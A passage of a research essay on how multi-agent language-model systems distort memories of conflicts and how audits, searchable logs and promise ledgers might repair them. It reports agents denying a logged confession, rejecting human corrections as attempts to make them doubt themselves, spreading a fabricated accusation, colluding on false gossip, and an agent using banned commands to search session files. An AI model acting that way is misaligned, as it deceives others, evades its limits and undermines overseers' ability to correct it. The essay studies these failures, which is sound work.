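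If Birch had kept a full record, it would have accepted Tuesday's refusal and the quarrel would have ended there. One omission keeps the quarrel going, as a single misread move can. Both agents correctly record every act from Tuesday on, so better summaries of the later events would not help. They disagree only about which refusals were responses to an earlier act, because their accounts start at different points. Alder could probably have stopped the quarrel on Tuesday by giving the skipped review as its reason for refusing, since this would have told Birch about the event missing from its record.

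Birch's omission could be an accident, but among people, such gaps tend to favor the teller. *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, 1990) compared people's stories of angering someone with their stories of being angered. Victims tended to describe lasting harm, while perpetrators tended to describe an isolated incident that was over.

There is hardly any evidence on whether language models slant their records in the same way. The closest test is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which let agents report publicly on their own conduct in a game about helping others. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes defected and reported that they had cooperated, which lowered their payoffs in the long run.

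An agent can use a public report to deceive others, but it gains nothing obvious by falsifying its own memory. A false report might still end up in that memory, because a summarizer later reads the chat that contains it. To test whether an agent's role biases its summary, an experimenter could have one model summarize the same log three times, as the offender, the victim and a bystander, and compare which offenses each summary keeps.

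### How one disagreement spreads

Other agents watch a quarrel and judge it. Game theorists study this as *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those with a reputation for helping others. In the usual model, a donor can give up a little to provide a recipient with a larger benefit, and observers then mark the donor as good or bad. Earlier research identified eight rules for judging and acting, the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation as long as everyone agrees on who is good.

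*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption. In its model, observers keep private opinions, miss some acts and misread others.

One error in a summary can spread conflict through a group even if no agent misreads anything afterwards. Suppose all the agents in a group think well of each other, except that an error in Alder's summary has led it to believe that Birch broke a promise. Alder refuses to help Birch and regards this as a justified punishment. Cedar still thinks well of Birch, so when it sees the refusal, it marks Alder as bad and refuses to help Alder. Alder considers itself in good standing, so it marks Cedar as bad in turn.

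Under all eight rules, the disagreement can end, because Alder will think well of Birch again after seeing it help an agent that Alder considers good. But under some of the rules, helping a bad agent is also an offense, so Alder marks Cedar as bad for helping Birch. The disagreement can then spread before Alder has a chance to correct its opinion of Birch.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated each rule alongside agents that always help and agents that always defect. Observers saw 90 percent of acts and misread 5 percent of those. The first two columns of the table describe the rules. The third shows how often a rule's followers consider each other good, and the fourth shows how often they consider constant defectors good. The last shows how common the rule was when agents could switch to more successful strategies and help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up.

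| Rule | Condemns a good agent for helping a bad one | Clears a bad agent that refuses another bad one | Followers seen as good | Defectors seen as good | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | No | No | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Yes | No | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | No | Yes | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | No | Yes | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | Yes | Yes | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
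| L6, stern judging | Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| L7, staying | No | No | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, judging | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Two features of the rules explain most of the errors in reputation. The four rules that condemn helping a bad agent give their own followers the worst reputations. The four rules that clear a bad agent for refusing to help another bad agent let constant defectors restore their reputations by defecting against each other.

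Stern judging has both weaknesses. It does very well when opinions are public, but when errors are private, its followers judge who is good no better than chance. Judging survives in half the population but produces no cooperation, because its followers eventually consider everyone bad.

Agents that follow the L1 or staying rule judge most others correctly but still make up less than a third of the population. They treat unconditional helpers so well that the helpers spread, and defectors then exploit them. Only followers of consistent standing can withstand competition from both unconditional helpers and defectors. But even when every agent follows that rule, agents cooperate less than 70 percent of the time once observers misread more than 5 percent of acts.

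In a large society, some disagreement is almost certain. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models agents that remember an assigned reputation incorrectly with a fixed probability, which is close to what a bad summary does. If this probability is *e* and the errors are independent, two agents that should agree about a third will disagree with probability

2*e*(1 − *e*)

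At *e* = 5 percent, this is 9.5 percent. With 27 agents, as in the Village, the chance that at least one of the other 26 has the wrong opinion of a given agent is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent.

Forgiveness, which ends feuds between two tit-for-tat players, does not solve this problem. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes two ways to forgive. In the first, an observer privately overlooks an offense, which causes new quarrels because it then disagrees with every observer that did not. In the second, an agent helps another while still considering it bad, which does less harm but hardly raises cooperation either.

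When observers make mistakes, keeping a score sustains cooperation much better than a verdict of good or bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let observers rate each other from −5 to +5, adding or subtracting a point after each act they saw. An agent counted as good at 0 or higher. Four of the eight rules tested (L1, consistent standing, staying and judging) then kept cooperation well above 75 percent even when observers misread 10 percent of acts.

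An observer would have to misread six good acts in a row to consider an agent with the top score bad. If observers misread one act in ten, the chance of that is one in a million, compared with one in ten under a simple verdict. But an agent with the top score can also defect six times before it loses its good name. For a written memory, the lower risk of error suggests that "Birch has kept nine promises and broken one" is a safer entry than "Birch is unreliable".

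### Gossip as a remedy and a risk

Agents could also reduce disagreement by telling each other what they know. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) reports that, in earlier theory, no cooperative rule is stable when agents' opinions are statistically independent. Wu and Silva trained simple learning agents, not language models, to play two games in which the agents averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents. Sharing opinions encouraged cooperation in both games.

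Averaging corrects an error only if most agents are right. Suppose four agents rate Birch +1 and Alder rates it −1. After they average, all five rate Birch +0.6. If Alder's rating came from a bad summary, the group has corrected most of Alder's error and shifted the other ratings by only 0.4. But if Alder is the only one that saw Birch break a promise, the group has replaced its best-informed rating with a less accurate one. Wu and Silva also warn that gossip can produce agreement on an inaccurate assessment.

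In Zhu and colleagues' main game, no two language-model agents meet more than once, so a donor gains from helping only if others hear about it. After each turn, the recipient posts written gossip about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. No other agent saw what happened, so the group relies on the recipient's summary.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 percent for Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

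Reasoning models mostly criticized defectors, while chat models mostly described defections in neutral terms. The neutral wording is a kind of softening, but it did little visible harm. The four chat models cooperated 87 percent of the time on average, and the four reasoning models 85 percent. A donor who reads a neutral report still learns that Birch refused to help.

Softening the judgment in an account of a conflict could matter more than softening its tone. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that current language models judge reputations too forgivingly and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

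In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested gossip and stored reputations separately. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents each kept a sentence and a score about every partner, and revised both after every meeting or piece of gossip. The table shows how often the agents cooperated at the end.

| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investing |
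|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added very little once the agents kept reputations from their own meetings. This suggests that an agent's own mistaken record of a partner does more damage than mistaken gossip, at least in a group of 20 where agents can judge most of their partners for themselves. In the energy scenario, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so agents that had to rely on it would have heard few complaints. Ren and colleagues did not test false gossip.

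Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the reports against their own experience and stopped helping the colluders. This result does not show how much help the honest agents lost because of the false criticism, since their payoffs could have fallen a good deal and still exceeded the colluders'.

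Simulations with simpler agents produced much worse results. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, cooperation disappeared in almost all runs, and in every run under stern judging. Simple standing and shunning (under which only helping good agents earns approval) resisted deception better.

Language models may do better because they can weigh a report against other evidence. But the colluders were also easy to discredit, since they defected every time. An honest agent with one bad entry in its summary would be a more persuasive source of false gossip, because the rest of what it says is true.

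Agents do not always check claims before passing them on. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent's owner gave it a made-up accusation against a person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list.

### How often agents adopt a group's false account

An agent may abandon an accurate memory when all the agents around it remember something else. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) measured this with 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

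Each of 13 models answered the questions alone, then answered them again after reading a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In a "generic" group, the other agents took turns supporting the wrong answer. In a "role-based" group, one agent proposed the wrong answer, another invented supporting details, a third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in.

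Every model took two versions of the test. In one, it answered with the discussion still in view. In the other, it condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs, then answered alone, using only that summary. Xu and colleagues call this long-term memory, though no time passes and the model writes only one summary. The summary version is more interesting for conflict histories because it resembles compaction.

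The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last row is the average of all 13 models.

| Model | Generic group, discussion in view | Generic group, from a summary | Role-based group, discussion in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |
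| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Average | 50% | 39% | 57% |

On average, discussion with a generic group led the models to abandon half of what they had known. Summarizing the discussion usually weakened its influence, perhaps because a summary keeps the claim but not the persuasion. After writing a summary, GPT-5 recovered almost fully, while Llama-3.1-8B became more convinced of the group's claim.

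The table omits summaries of role-based discussions because the published figures conflict. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost only 1.7 percent of its correct answers in this condition, but also that its error rate rose to 39.3 percent, from 17.6 percent when it answered alone. That loss could have raised its error rate to 19 percent at most. The figures for several other models conflict in the same way, so GPT-5's apparent recovery from a role-based group may not be real.

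The number of agents mattered too. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of lost answers in a generic group rose from about 37 percent with one other agent to 56 percent with seven. Role-based groups were most persuasive with six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think the models treated such a well-coordinated crowd as suspicious.

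Two changes to the prompt reduced the effect. One told the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and to justify any departure from it, which lowered GPT-4o's losses to a generic group from 46 to 18 percent when it could see the discussion. The other told the agent to examine who was trying to persuade it and how, which lowered the losses to 27 percent.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of resistance also helped, but it made the model resist the group even when the group was right. The model abandoned 99 percent of its correct answers under pressure from a role-based group before training and 18 percent afterward. After training, it also abandoned 39 percent of its correct answers when the group agreed with them. Adding examples in which the group was right reduced that 39 percent to 1 percent, and the model still abandoned only 22 percent of its correct answers under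 pressure from a misleading group.

These questions were about facts the models had learned in training. No model learned in training whether Birch skipped a review on Monday, so an agent in a quarrel has only its summary to rely on. The advice to trust its own knowledge first will help if the summary is accurate, but will make the agent harder to correct if the summary is wrong.

### A denied confession and a missing document

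The AI Village has had both problems. During the game in which some agents secretly sabotaged a shared project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted a routine update mentioning that it was a saboteur. Kozobarich reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out the confession, Sonnet denied having made it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, and Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

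The logs were accurate, but some agents could not find the message themselves, and others began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologized for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its records.

Sonnet may have been bluffing when it made the denial, since saboteurs in the game were supposed to avoid detection. Kozobarich's account does not settle whether it was bluffing or its memory had failed. The other agents' reaction is more revealing, because they had proof and gave it up. Yet in the same game they upheld their vote against Claude Code despite an administrator's correction. In both cases the agents seem to have gone along with whatever the group was coming to believe.

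In the other incident, the agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction as an attempt to make them doubt their own minds. Their logs contained a long search and many messages about the document, but as Kozobarich points out, this proved only that they had searched.

Agreement among agents can be weaker evidence than it seems. If five agents work independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If one agent makes a claim and the other four copy it into their memories, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 10. An agent that reads only the five summaries cannot tell these cases apart unless the summaries record where the claim came from.

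Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) later wrote a Village document that treats the episode as a turning point. In its version, the agents discovered that people with power over them might deny something they had all experienced, and they decided to believe one another. An agent that reads this account will conclude that the humans denied something true, and it may be less willing to believe the next correction.

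## How can a distorted record be detected and repaired?

An agent cannot find the errors in its summary by rereading it. In a pilot run for *Delivery, Not Storage*, a model wrote in its summary that it had kept all ten facts it was supposed to remember, but the summary contained none of them. Finding an error requires comparing the summary with something outside it. The best candidate is the verbatim log, which agent software usually keeps and which most repairs also depend on.

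### An audit with known defections

An audit starts from a log in which the experimenter knows every promise and every defection. A summarizer compacts this same log several times, because a model's output varies between runs. The experimenter then scores each event on four points: whether the summary includes it, whether the summary names the right agent, how serious the summary makes the act seem (from 0 to 10), and whether the event appears in the right order. Order matters because a partner that apologizes and then misses a deadline is worse than one that misses a deadline and then apologizes.

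These invented results come from ten summaries of one short log.

| Event in the log | Kind | Present | Right agent | Severity, log → summaries | Right order | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch misses a deadline it promised to meet | Defection | 6 | 6 | 5 → 3 | 5 | 4 missed |
| Birch apologizes and does the work | Cooperation | 4 | 4 | – | 3 | 0 false |
| Cedar deletes Alder's draft | Defection | 10 | 8 | 8 → 8 | 10 | 2 missed |
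| Birch reviews Alder's code the same day | Cooperation | 7 | 7 | – | 7 | 2 false |
| Cedar skips a test it promised to run | Defection | 5 | 5 | 4 → 1 | 5 | 7 missed |
| Cedar restores the draft from a backup | Cooperation | 9 | 9 | – | 9 | 0 false |

A defection counts as missed if the summary omits it, attributes it to another agent, or softens it until it no longer reads as a defection. The skipped test appears in five of the ten summaries, but two of those describe it as a change of plan, so seven summaries miss it. Two summaries attribute the deletion of the draft to Birch, but Cedar deleted it, and Birch was reviewing code that day. Each of these two summaries therefore contains two errors, a missed defection by Cedar and a false one by Birch.

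The log has three defections and three cooperative acts, so ten summaries give 30 chances for each kind of error:

*a* = 13/30 ≈ 43%

*b* = 2/30 ≈ 7%

By the formulas given earlier, two tit-for-tat players with these records would cooperate about 87 percent of the time. However, a partner would gain by alternating between defection and cooperation, because the records miss 43 percent of defections and the threshold at their rate of false defections is 29 percent.

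Neither rate covers the apology, which six of the ten summaries omit. Omitting it doesn't create a false defection, but it makes the earlier defection look unresolved, so the experimenter should report omitted apologies separately.

The false-defection rate needs the largest sample, because even a low rate can start feuds. If an audit finds no false defections among *n* independent cooperative acts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Thirty acts therefore cannot rule out a rate of 10 percent, and ruling out 1 percent takes about 300. Ten summaries of the same event are not independent, so summarizing many logs is better than summarizing one log many times. Some logs should also go through repeated compaction, because losses add up.

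Software can do part of the scoring. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a study of short records for checking agents' conduct, a script used the results of the agents' actions to label which actions broke a rule. The researchers also wrote pairs of rules that differed in one detail, which changed the right verdict. An audit could likewise ask a grader whether Birch deleted the draft and then whether Cedar did. A grader that responds only to general signs of trouble in the summary will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

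A summarizer may also summarize more carefully if it recognizes that it is being tested. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social simulations with language models, showed six recent models the instructions from published studies and asked what each study was about. The models identified the purpose in 65 percent of cases overall, and in about 84 percent for games and social dilemmas. An audit should therefore hide the test defections in an ordinary work log and use the agent's normal compaction prompt.

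### Does the error change what the agent does?

An error is harmless if the agent would have acted the same way without it. The replays proposed earlier for Diplomacy can test this in any setting, by comparing the decisions the agent makes when given the original summary and when given a corrected one. The two summaries should be equally long, as the true and invented histories were in the trust game that Liu and colleagues tested. A third version, reworded but with the same meaning as the original, would show how much the agent's decisions vary even when the content doesn't change.

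A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each version:

16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

Here *p* is the average defection rate and δ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. The rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the earlier example, missed defections lowered retaliation from 90 to 66 percent, which takes about 50 runs per version to detect. False defections raised unprovoked defection from 10 to 14 percent, which takes about 1,050 runs per version.

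Testing only summaries that contain the error takes far fewer runs. The agent in the example defects 90 percent of the time after reading of a defection and 10 percent of the time otherwise, so fewer than ten runs of each version would be enough. Multiplying the effect found in these runs by the error rate from the audit gives the overall effect.

### A log the agent can search

The simplest repair leaves the summary as it is and gives the agent a way to check it. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) call their version GrepMem in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. The agent software adds every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the context window fills up, the model writes a summary as usual, but it also gets a tool that searches the file for a text pattern. The tool returns either the matching lines in chronological order, with some surrounding text, or just the number of matches.

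The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use GrepMem and several other methods. In the ContextBench test, the model read up to 968,000 tokens of records in portions and then answered questions it had not seen in advance. Another test covered the history of an agent's run, and many of its questions were about causes or changes. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Exact values | Finding and counting log entries | History of an agent's run |
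|---|---|---|---|
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.1% |
| Editable notes with a searchable archive | 99.9% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Summary only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 45.2% |
| Old tool results hidden | 20.7% | 6.6% | 44.9% |

An agent in a conflict needs both kinds of answer. "How many promises has Birch broken?" resembles the counting questions, where the searchable log made a very large difference. "Why did Alder refuse to test the page?" is more like the questions in the last column, where GrepMem beat a plain summary by less than a point, which could be chance.

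Counting broken promises is harder than counting entries in a service log because promises have no fixed format. A search for "promise" will not find "I'll have it done by noon", and a missed deadline that nobody mentioned leaves no line to find. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that text search may work less well when no obvious pattern identifies the information.

GrepMem used 19 percent more tokens than summaries alone on ContextBench. On the questions about an agent's run, it used 2.3 times as many because the agent searched about 19 times per run, and the searches brought almost no benefit. The gains can also depend on training. On a research task with three questions at once, GrepMem scored 4.3 points below the summary method before training and 8.8 points above it afterward, partly because training made the summary method worse.

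### Agents that do not look

The agents in these tests had a question to answer, but when Birch asks Alder for a favor, nothing prompts Alder to check the log first. Agents often don't consult their archives. In a run for *Delivery, Not Storage*, Claude Sonnet 5 started a coding task with four useful notes in its memory store, tools for reading them and instructions to use them, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. This was a single run, but Kozobarich noticed the same habit in the AI Village.

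Agents do search when they know that something is missing. At the end of the long Claude Haiku 4.5 run described earlier, the model had to write down ten facts that its summaries had lost. It searched the software's saved session files until it found them, using commands that its instructions had banned.

The software can also look up the record for the agent. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, each note has a trigger, such as the opening of a particular file, and the software inserts the note into the prompt when the trigger occurs. In 75 checks over two runs, it never inserted a note at the wrong moment. In a society of agents, the trigger could be a message from Birch to Alder. The software would then find the record of their past dealings and add it to Alder's prompt before Alder replies. None of the studies discussed here has tried this with a conflict history.

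Even a correct record in the prompt may have no effect. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave GPT-4.1-mini tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session that had since changed. In 55 tasks, the memory system put the latest value in the prompt, and the agent acted on it in only 30. (A human check suggested that the true number was slightly higher.)

Changing the heading above a record may make agents more likely to act on it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), agents satisfied 10 of 19 constraints when they received notes from past sessions in the original form. They satisfied 18 of 19 when the prompt presented the notes as standing instructions that remained in force, and 8 of 20 when it presented them as a general summary. The samples are small, and the notes concerned users' wishes rather than conflicts between agents. Still, "Birch owes Alder a review" might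 influence Alder more if it is presented as a current obligation than if the same fact appears in a list of past events.

### Short notes that lead back to the original

A searchable log doesn't alert an agent to what its summary has left out. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, tested a method that marks what was removed. The agent chooses tool results it has already read and replaces each with a short note at the same place in the conversation. The software stores the exact original, which the agent can retrieve using a reference number in the note.

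In the main test, an agent with an archive debugged an online shop and then took on an unrelated task. It reduced 2.2 million characters of results to fewer than 10,000 characters of notes. Its final prompt contained about 232,000 tokens, compared with 912,000 for an agent that kept everything, and its estimated cost was at most $1.44, compared with about $4.38. Both agents passed the same two main tests, though the one with the archive took 17 percent longer.

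The agent never opened the archive, so this test provides little evidence of whether an agent would notice a bad note and go back to the original. The method also did not always help. It saved nothing on an app-building task, and in an earlier experiment the archiving agent scored 4 out of 12 for quality, while the agent that kept everything scored 6. A repeat with the archive also scored 6.

*ReFold* (2026), which proposes another reversible method, points out that removing old text can also make the next call more expensive, because the server can't reuse computation it has already done.

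The reference number is useful in a conflict history even if the agent that wrote the note never follows it. Cedar or a human could use it to check whether Alder's note about Birch is fair. Franke's software lets an agent archive only tool results, not its own messages or those from users. Messages between agents would therefore stay in view word for word at least until an ordinary compaction, unless they arrived through a tool.

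### Going back to the log for each new summary

If an agent needs a summary, the summarizer can write it from the log each time instead of updating the previous one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* compared the two approaches on the 19 puzzles mentioned at the start. When GPT-5.4 turned all the solutions into a memory in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53 percent by the tenth round.

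The researchers then ran a larger set of puzzles and restricted what each update could do.

| What an update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing, because the agent kept the raw records | 76.6% |

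When the model could only add new entries, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20 points. The researchers attribute this to earlier conclusions biasing how the model interprets new material. This could easily happen in a quarrel, where a summarizer that has just read "Birch is unreliable" might take Birch's next delay as further proof. If it saw only the day's log, it would have to judge the delay without that earlier conclusion.

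More capable models also have this problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory. With full control over its own memory, it reached 80 percent at its best, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps.

Raw records eventually outgrow any context window, so an agent can keep them only for selected events, such as promises and breaches. They also contain old and new facts side by side. In Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changed facts, agents that retrieved past passages by similarity succeeded in 35 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the subject. The retrieved passages did not indicate which value was the latest. Agents that read the full transcripts in order succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of cases, and agents with a summary rewritten after each session succeeded in 70 to 100 percent.

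An apology changes the meaning of an earlier breach, so software that retrieves a record of a breach should also retrieve, in order, the records of what later happened between the same two agents.

### A ledger of promises

A *ledger* keeps one entry for each promise and updates its status as things happen. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use a standard definition of a commitment with four parts:

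*c* = ⟨*A*, *y*, φ, α⟩

Agent *A* owes *y* the action α once the condition φ holds. In the invented example from the first section, Birch owes Alder a proofread report once Alder has tested the website. A useful entry also needs a deadline, a status and links to the numbered events in the log:

| Field | Entry | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes whom | Birch owes Alder | 1 |
| Action | Proofread the report by noon on day 3 | 1 |
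| Condition | Alder tests the website (done) | 1, 2 |
| Status | Missed the deadline; done on day 4 | 4, 8 |
| Reason given | Birch blamed Cedar's request, then withdrew the excuse | 5, 7 |
| Released by Alder | No | – |

The status is the most important field. Wei and colleagues put an assistant in a simulated workplace chat, where it promised one person to do something later, such as book a room. In some runs, that person or their named deputy then canceled the request. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room anyway in 67 percent of these runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Reminding the models whom they had promised did not help, and it made this error more common in three of four models. Telling them whether they still had to keep the promise helped. When the agents kept their own ledger, the error disappeared in four of five models.

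A ledger should also record who released an agent from a promise. When a colleague with no authority told the assistant not to bother, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise in 83 percent of runs. Birch could make the same mistake and drop a promise to Alder because Cedar said it could. A paragraph of rules about who may cancel a request largely fixed this in the larger models. gpt-6-luna handled 49 percent of cases correctly with the rules alone and 83 percent with both the rules and a ledger.

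A model can make mistakes when it writes the entries. In Mishra and Mishra's IT tasks that required several facts, success with a structured store fell from 100 to 40 percent when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting the facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes some safeguards. Each entry names who proposed an arrangement and cites the evidence. The assistant's own proposals stay "pending" until the user accepts them, which would help against invented commitments. The software looks up the original exchange before an action with consequences.

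The same design tells the agent to trust the ledger over a summary that contradicts it. Such a rule seems necessary. Mishra and Mishra found that a fact store combined with retrieved passages did worse on facts that had changed than the store alone, because the passages brought back the outdated facts.

Checking a ledger can take fewer tokens than rereading the log. Nagarajan and colleagues had a model write an account of what an agent had done, without knowing what would later be checked. A second copy of the model then judged from this account whether the agent had broken various rules. On all eight sets of rules, it did at least as well as a copy that reread the whole record, and on four it did clearly better. Eight separate checks took about a fifth as many tokens with the accounts as with the full record. A single check took slightly more, because the model had to write the account first.

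For rules that combined several facts, free prose worked better than a form with fixed sections, so a conflict ledger might benefit from a short narrative next to its fields. The accounts failed when they did not record who had acted. They also missed evidence in the content of messages, which is a serious weakness in a record of quarrels because agents use messages to promise, lie and apologize.

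*Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise something their tools do not allow. If Birch was never able to open Alder's file, the ledger should record this, because an agent that promised too much may deserve a different response from one that changed its mind.

### A record both sides can contest

A private ledger can still contain only one agent's version of events. In a shared ledger, Alder and Birch can each see what the other has recorded and object to it. Alder would first enter its complaint as a claim, with links to the log. Birch could then accept the claim, dispute it with its own links, or add that it has since done the work. The agents that voted out Claude Code in the Village could have used a shared ledger to attach the administrator's correction to their accusation, so that later readers would see both.

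Suppose the original records miss 2 percent of defections and list 10 percent of cooperative moves as defections. Two tit-for-tat players relying on these records cooperate 17 percent of the time. If the accused agent can dispute entries and gets 80 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones deleted, the share of cooperative moves listed as defections falls to 2 percent, the share of missed defections rises to about 12 percent, and cooperation rises to 86 percent. But if the agent can get half of the true entries deleted, it earns more by always defecting. An agent that disputes an entry should therefore have its account added to the entry, and only someone who has checked the log should be able to delete it.

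Engineers have mostly worked on making shared records hard to alter. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a log for settling disputes between organizations in which every entry carries a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and from the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *f*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Changing an old event *e* changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who holds a later hash can detect the change.

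Sealing a record protects it from tampering but does nothing if the record was false when an agent wrote it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a record can be intact and signed and still be false or lack an event that somebody suppressed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a record is worth sealing because it contains the full account of a decision. A summary leaves out part of that account, so sealing one would only preserve its distortions.

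The Village's logs of Claude Sonnet 4.5's confession were accurate, so tampering was not the problem there either. A link that every agent could open might have helped more than a hash.

Disputes also need someone to decide them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for valuable agreements. It adds that this works only at human speed, which would be too slow for a dispute over a proofread report. It also warns that a record of past conduct is useless if an agent can return under a new identity.

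There is little evidence that shared records improve cooperation. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between companies' agents, measured no benefit and claims none. It hypothesizes only that a shared record helps agents that join late or recover from an interruption, as long as they all belong to one circle of trust. When companies must hide their terms from each other, the shared record largely splits into separate records for each pair. Agents after a compaction are in much the same position as those recovering from an interruption, so the hypothesis seems worth testing on them.

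### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

All these repairs require new software, whereas an instruction to be accurate takes almost no effort to add. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions and settings matter when small models repeatedly translate a text into another language and back. One chain, through Thai, began with a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 10 rounds, the report described a bus being fined. After 50, it described the bus being hit by a rock and receiving compensation, so the offender had become the victim.

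Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced the damage in translation chains between English and French. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling for all 100 rounds. A stricter prompt also preserved more of the facts than a simple one.

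At a low temperature, a summarizer that misreads Birch's excuse will probably misread it the same way every time, so comparing several summaries of the same log would no longer expose the error. An audit should use the temperature that the agents run at.

*The PIMMUR Principles* tests the instruction itself more directly by repeating an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt told them to do this "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted significantly faster. The drift was not clearly different from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though a test of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

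The paper treats the instruction as a flaw because it studies how agents behave when nobody steers them. For someone designing a compaction prompt, the same result is a reason to include the instruction. But the experiment measured only how similar the messages were in meaning, and two messages can score as very similar while blaming different agents.

The experiments with lost rules showed that instructing the summarizer is not enough by itself, and that pinning the rules works much better. A request for accuracy also leaves the summarizer to decide what is important. A prompt that asks for each promise, who made it and whether they kept it would at least specify what is important in a conflict history.

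### Remembering and forgiving

An accurate record can damage cooperation, as it did in most of Liu and colleagues' games when agents could see more past rounds. Letting summaries blur old quarrels is an unreliable remedy, because what gets blurred doesn't depend on whether the harm was repaired. In the invented audit, the summary described the deleted draft most harshly and the skipped test most leniently, even though the draft had been restored and the test was never run.

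An agent with an accurate record could choose to forgive a first offense, or any offense that the partner has made good, and still know that the offense occurred. Better records without forgiveness could reduce cooperation. Tit-for-tat players whose error rates are both 2 percent cooperate only half the time, compared with 87 percent for players with the audited summaries. If they forgive a quarter of recorded defections, they cooperate 95 percent of the time, as calculated earlier, and a partner still gains nothing by alternating. A developer who repairs the agents' memory should therefore check how the agents respond to the defections they can now see.

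The ledger could help keep old quarrels from dominating the prompt. The software could mark Birch's late report as settled and show Alder only that word and a link to the details in the log. It is unclear whether this would avoid the effect of long records, since Liu and colleagues tested full lists of moves. If Birch breaks its next three promises, Alder can follow the link, count the earlier breach too, and stop forgiving.
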